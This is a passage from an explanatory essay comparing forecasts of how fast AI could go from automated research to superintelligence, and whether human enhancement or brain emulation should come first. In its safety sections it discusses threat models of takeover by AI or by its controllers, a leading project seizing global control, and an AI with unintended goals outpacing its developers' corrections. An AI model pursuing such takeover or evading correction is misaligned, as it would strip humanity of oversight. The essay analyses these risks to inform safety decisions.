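So 118 years of human research take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulations gave a median of about a year. Their range for the 95-year estimate ran from 2.4 years to a million, and if the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80 per cent range for superintelligence was June 2027 to beyond 2100.

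The short total depends on research speeding up by factors of hundreds and thousands, which nobody has observed in any kind of research. If a shortage of experimental compute capped the speed-up at 32-fold, one of the ceilings calculated earlier, the last two stages alone would take more than three and a half years. Kokotajlo and Lifland could reply that a superintelligent researcher would learn far more from each experiment, so a ceiling based on adding more researchers of the same quality doesn't apply. The most important open question in these models is probably how much research taste can make up for scarce compute.

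The AI Futures Project built its revised model of December 2025 around that question. In the new model, AI's research taste improves while ideas get harder to find, and whether progress runs away depends on which effect is stronger. With the old model's median settings, each doubling of the speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, if only taste improves, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than 10 months at the old ratio and about six and a half years at the new one. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of the new model's simulations.

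The change came mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AIs' taste improves. That estimate was based on indirect evidence, namely how fast AI has moved through the human range on other measures. Lifland says in the interview that there has been essentially no public research on that rate.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26 per cent chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and 43 per cent within three years. Lifland then raised these to 30 and 60 per cent by judgement, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip-making and the wider economy. AXRP records a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps more.

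In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project added the time needed to train each new AI system to its takeoff model, which lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case real research has slow steps that the model lacks. In the same update, the project estimated that AI progress had so far run at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a good record for a detailed scenario, but it covers only the years before the takeoff, and the takeoff could still go quite differently.

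### Tenfold faster within a year and a half

The calculation by Chan and colleagues mentioned earlier is the simplest of the recent ones. In it, r is between 1.2 and 1.9, and progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

This result sounds more dramatic than Forethought's, but progress in the first year is much slower. Chan and colleagues start from the recent pace, at which software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. The first year therefore brings about 3.7 doublings instead of the usual 2.7, and the rest of the nine doublings come in the following five months or so. If the arrival of millions of AI researchers also made progress eight times as fast from the start, as in Forethought's median case, all nine doublings would take about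 two months instead of 17.

| Forecast | Start of the clock | Central result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | full automation | probably over 3 years of progress in the first year | initial speed-up |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | superhuman coder | superintelligence in about 1 year | speed-ups of 250× and more |
| AXRP (Lifland) | automated coder | superintelligence in about 2 years | growth of research taste |
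| Chan and colleagues | full automation | tenfold pace after about 1.5 years | r stays above 1, with no other bottleneck |

The calculation ignores shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues also note that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. A tenfold speedup in AI research therefore doesn't establish when superintelligence would arrive.

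### What other forecasters expect

Other forecasters disagree just as widely. A naive extrapolation by Ajeya Cotra reaches superintelligence within a year, but it assumes that the recent acceleration will continue, which is the point on which the models differ.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were much more sceptical in 2025. According to Forethought, they doubted that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than about tenfold. By Forethought's measure, a tenfold improvement equals only about one year's growth in effective compute.

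Expert surveys are of limited help here. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Neither date measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. The two descriptions also seem nearly equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through. The survey is also out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

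### Software, then chips, then factories

If a software explosion fades, AI can still speed up the production of hardware. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of that production AI has taken over:

- In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on the chips that already exist.
- In the second kind, AI also designs better chips, which existing factories make.
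- In the third, AI and robots run the whole industrial base, including mines, power stations, chip factories and the factories that build more robots.

Each of these loops is slower than the one before because each round of improvement takes longer. A company can use some software improvements the same day, and others after a training run of a few months. A new chip design has to be manufactured in large enough numbers to matter. Expanding the industrial base requires building the factories first. Ten doublings at Forethought's median starting pace for software would take less than four months. If robots could double the number of chip factories every year, which would be extremely fast, ten doublings would still take ten years.

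The slower feedback loops, such as AI-driven chip research, may still go further than the software loop. Chip research has shown much higher returns to effort than software research, so it is more likely to keep accelerating once AI does it. More chips also allow larger experiments, which could restart stalled software progress. In *AI 2027*, the intelligence explosion happens in 2027 and an industrial explosion follows in 2028.

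Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains how someone could instead expect the whole process to take decades. If scarce compute keeps AI from improving quickly, and regulation and construction times keep it from changing the economy quickly, each loop slows the other. AI gets slightly better and automates slightly more of the economy, and the proceeds fund the next slight improvement. But the hardware loop also makes very long takeoffs less likely, since it keeps adding compute after software research slows down. Halstead thinks that if this loop were included, the step from automated coder to top-expert AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years.

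### Does any model give a takeoff of days?

Most of these results fall into Bostrom's moderate class, in which takeoff lasts months or years. A slow takeoff of decades remains possible, and Lifland's estimates give roughly a 20 per cent chance that takeoff lasts more than ten years.

A takeoff of days appears only at the extremes. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the tenth doubling takes about 12 days, and all the later ones together take just over five weeks. By then, however, 17 months have passed since full automation, and the equation has no limit to stop efficiency from becoming infinite.

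Forethought's model includes a limit. At its median initial speed-up, six years of overall progress would take 18 months if the pace held, and at the highest speed-up of 32 it would take four and a half months. For the same progress to take under two weeks, the speed-up, r and the benefit of adding more researchers must all start at the top of their ranges, which very rarely happens in Forethought's simulations. The basic model also assumes that every improvement takes effect at once, whereas large training runs now last months.

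Takeoff as Bostrom defines it would take longer than any of these estimates, because it starts earlier, when AI matches an ordinary adult, and ends later, when AI far exceeds humanity's combined intellect. A two-week software explosion would cover only part of it.

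## Would it be safer if another route came first?

Takeoff speed matters for safety because it takes time to notice a mistake, find its cause and try something else. If an AI system turned out to have goals its developers didn't intend, they might have years to correct it in a slow takeoff. In a takeoff of a few weeks, a more capable successor could be running before anyone had finished investigating.

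A fast takeoff can also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If software efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, a six-month lead is 13 doublings, which makes the leader's software about 8,000 times as efficient. According to Brundage's *Superintelligence review*, Bostrom thinks a single project could get far enough ahead to achieve its goals worldwide, whatever they are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists two such dangers, a takeover by AI and a takeover by the people who control it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) argues that the length of the takeoff may matter less than who would steer it, a few developers or society as a whole.

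A slow route to superintelligence would improve safety only if its results came before superintelligent AI and made that AI less dangerous. Genetic enhancement, for example, could take a century to produce modest gains while AI research carried on at its own pace.

### Changing the order

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) argued that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, because some country or company would break the ban. But they may be able to change how fast different technologies arrive, and so which comes first. His principle of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, for example, it favours vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostic tests over anything that would help someone make a biological weapon.

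To decide which technology should come first, we can ask how much each would help with the dangers of the other. Bostrom thought superintelligence could help people defend themselves against self-replicating nanomachines, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He therefore wanted superintelligence first. But he thought nanotechnology would make brain emulation much easier, so it might be worth having early if emulation was the safer route to superintelligence. He also wanted to promote intelligence augmentation, since smarter people could deal better with many kinds of threat.

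*Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, announced a paper on when the principle is workable. IFP's *Preparing for Launch* applies it within AI, arguing that the United States should speed up beneficial and defensive technologies. The principle is harder to apply to something that speeds up both beneficial and harmful technologies, as smarter people might.

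### Smarter people first

In 2014 Bostrom wrote that enhancing human biology first was "perhaps the most attractive path" to machine superintelligence (The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*). He didn't expect enhanced people to keep up with the machines. He thought they would probably build superintelligent machines sooner than we would, but that their greater competence would make up for the earlier arrival.

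Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, make a stronger argument. They think AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, is solvable but far beyond today's researchers. The book's *Why would making humans smarter help?* compares these researchers to alchemists, who couldn't tell a plausible theory from a method that would make gold. The alchemists survived their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone. They also reject giving the problem to AI, because they think an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer.

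Enhanced humans, by contrast, would come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and basic motives as other people. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves and stop expecting bad ideas to work. Their example is Einstein himself, who discovered general relativity by thinking carefully about very little evidence. But he also spent decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Great ability clearly helps people find good ideas, but there is less evidence that it stops them from trusting bad ones.

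Such people might help even if they couldn't solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) suggests that they could write better treaties, or speed up medicine so much that there was less reason to rush towards AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) adds a general argument called the reversal test. Making everyone less intelligent would surely not reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the best possible, so more intelligence would probably help. tsvibt admits that this isn't a proof.

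The gains would have to be very large. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above average, or 105 IQ points. Ten rounds of iterated embryo selection could add that much only if the genetic score used to choose embryos captured nearly all of the genetic variance in intelligence. With a score that captures a tenth of it, the gain would be about 36 points, which would put the average child at a level that about one person in 120 reaches today. Some children in a large group would be far more able than the average, but the goal probably requires much better genetic scores or very many successful gene edits.

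### Would they arrive in time?

*FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* argues for engineering the DNA that children inherit, but concedes that the method is "almost totally useless" if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives within 15 years. The essay uses AGI to mean AI that could improve itself and would probably take over the world soon afterwards. It still favours the method because AGI may take much longer, and even a small reduction in extinction risk is worth a lot.

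The essay's example assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. Suppose enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, or in year 40 with more funding now. The extra funding helps only if AGI would have arrived between years 40 and 50. The essay does the calculation for yearly chances of 5 and 10 per cent, and the last row of the table extends it to 20 per cent.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Chance of no AGI by year 30 | By year 40 | By year 50 | Risk avoided by succeeding in year 40, not 50 |
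|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 13% | 7.7% | 5.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The last row is closer to the views of forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues, who predict automated AI research in 2027. If they are roughly right, enhancement will come too late unless something else delays AI. The essay argues that today's models mostly reproduce what people already know, and that faster coding won't do much for the most important research. METR's assessment of Anthropic partly supports the second point, since it found that AI still did little of the most important work alone. But it also found faster progress, which is a reason not to count on having decades.

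More money would shorten only part of the wait for genetically enhanced adults. In a discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant suggests that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within five or ten years. The children would then need about 25 years to grow up and train. Enhancing people who are already adults would avoid that delay, but according to the FAQ essay it probably wouldn't be faster overall, because nobody has a method that is likely to work.

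Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement can't win a race. They want AI companies to shut down first, and they expect the enhanced researchers would then need years or decades. The FAQ essay argues that a pause also needs something like enhancement, because a pause without progress towards a lasting solution only postpones the danger. If enhancement is the only solution, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

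A pause of thirty years or more would be very hard to maintain. Inspectors can find large data centres, but people can use ordinary computers to look for better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite efficiency gains of only 1.5-fold a year for small training runs. Even at that rate, and with no improvement in chips, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need only one after about 28 years. The pause would therefore have to cover research on algorithms too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose this.

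### Would they speed up AI as well?

More capable people could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose such AI is 20 years away at the present pace and a solution to alignment is 40. If enhanced researchers double the speed of both, AI arrives in 10 years and the solution in 20, so AI still comes first. For the solution to come first, enhancement would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as it speeds up AI.

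*HIA and X-risk part 2*, in which tsvibt collects the arguments against enhancement, gives several reasons to expect the opposite. AI research pays better. It also offers many experiments that quickly show whether an idea works, so many people can make progress at once. The hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, and researchers may have to solve them one after another. Regulation may gain least, because it depends on persuasion and negotiation, which take time however clever the negotiators are.

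tsvibt's own view is that enhancement would help more than it hurts. It is easier to build an AI that does great damage than one that does great good, so good outcomes depend more on new ideas. Smarter AI researchers might also understand the danger better and stop. But a commenter points out that millions of living people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the danger from AI. This is only weak evidence about people far beyond that level, though it does suggest that high intelligence alone doesn't lead people to work on the problem.

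### Emulations first

An emulation would start out as a copy of a human mind. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon argues that emulation may help people build safe AI, though it would not be a stable end state. A 2023 workshop, described in Foresight Institute's *Neurotech workshops reports*, assessed which emulation research people could speed up to reduce the risk from unaligned AI.

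Bostrom considers three possible advantages of emulations, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 27*:

- We know more about how people behave than about how a new AI would. But nobody knows how an emulation would behave after its owners modified it, and engineers can design an AI to be easier to understand.
- An emulation might inherit human values. But a copy could be good enough to do useful work without preserving the person's character, and people are often not very nice.
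- The takeoff might be slower, which could make it easier to control. But it is unclear why it would be slower, and a slow takeoff makes it more likely that several competing powers emerge, which Bostrom considers bad.

Even after emulations existed, someone could still build a more powerful AI from scratch, and the world would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Bostrom thinks the second could be safer than going straight to AI. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the new AI would have a smaller advantage over the minds trying to control it. The project with the best emulations might also have a long enough lead to develop AI without rushing.

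As an invented example, suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe. If emulations come first, suppose the transition to emulations carries a 10 per cent risk and the later transition to AI carries a 15 per cent risk. The total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, which is lower than the risk of going straight to AI.

But Bostrom expects emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produces even a crude copy of a mind. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a whole person, so it could be powerful without having human motives, and its developers might not understand why it works. If it carries a 50 per cent risk in the example, promoting emulation does more harm than good once the chance of neuromorphic AI coming first is above about 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably makes the first transition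 safer, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems in whole brain emulation would be quite bad, because AI developers could use the partial results long before anyone had a complete emulation. It argues that using machine learning to fill the gaps in a brain model would make this worse. The resulting model might act like a person for thirty seconds and then slowly diverge from human behaviour, because it learned in ways no human does. The essay says that mapping the brain's wiring may be an exception.

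Language models became powerful without brain maps, so partial results from brain emulation research may help AI developers less than Bostrom feared in 2014. But people learn from far less data than models do, and an emulation project that discovered how they do it could speed up AI considerably. Emulation is so far off that it would come first only if AI development paused for a long time, and the same is true of enhancement.

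### Risks of the other routes

Enhancement could create its own conflicts. If only rich families or a few countries had access, other people might lose faith in their own future, and rival governments might race to build AI to keep up. Governments might also force people to use the technology, or parents might raise enhanced children to serve a cause. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a small early group of enhanced people could share the same mistakes and be trusted too much. Raising IQ without raising wisdom might also give people more power than they have the self-control to handle.

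Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people could reasonably fear a power grab by the enhanced researchers. They think the problem is manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with good incentives. These conditions would exclude most people from the programme, but tsvibt thinks restricting access is largely unworkable and ethically fraught.

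Emulations could themselves be the victims. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that AI development should avoid both building dangerous systems and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims can conflict. Shulman's proposals to test the loyalty of copies and replace them with earlier saved versions would make emulations easier to control, but if emulations have feelings, the same measures could amount to imprisoning and killing people.

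### Slowing AI directly

Some people would rather slow AI down without promoting another route. Yudkowsky and Soares say people who reject enhancement can still join them in calling for a shutdown and argue about enhancement later.

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts the cost of such a delay for people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 years if it arrived safely and cured ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average when

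(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research during a delay, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. He often favours developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

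The result depends heavily on counting only people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction would be a far greater loss, and a much longer delay could be justified. The result also depends on superintelligence extending life enormously, which nobody can yet show.

Waiting has other dangers. If the world faced a 0.1 per cent chance of some other catastrophe each year, a thirty-year delay would carry about a 3 per cent risk of one. At 1 per cent a year, the risk would be 26 per cent. In his 2014 book, Bostrom judged these background risks to be low compared with the risk from AI, which is a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad.

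Grace's *Superintelligence 27* reports that Kenzi Amodei finds Bostrom's conclusion about hardware plausible but questions this reason for it. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must therefore be extremely hard, and it may still be ahead of us. An AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be just as visible as they would have been, so that kind of AI probably isn't what stops civilisations. Amodei concludes that we should worry more about other dangers, especially those that could strike before AI arrives. She also doubts Bostrom's suggestion that we already have enough computing power to get most of its benefits for communication and deliberation, since people in the 1800s could have thought the same about machines.

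Her first argument is weaker if the hard step is behind us, and one participant in the discussion thinks it was the origin of cellular life. Another points out that an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet, so the empty sky is no evidence against this having happened. The argument still shows that there are reasons besides impatience to object to a long pause. A five-year pause would add much less background risk than a thirty-year one, but a child enhanced at its start would barely have begun school when it ended.
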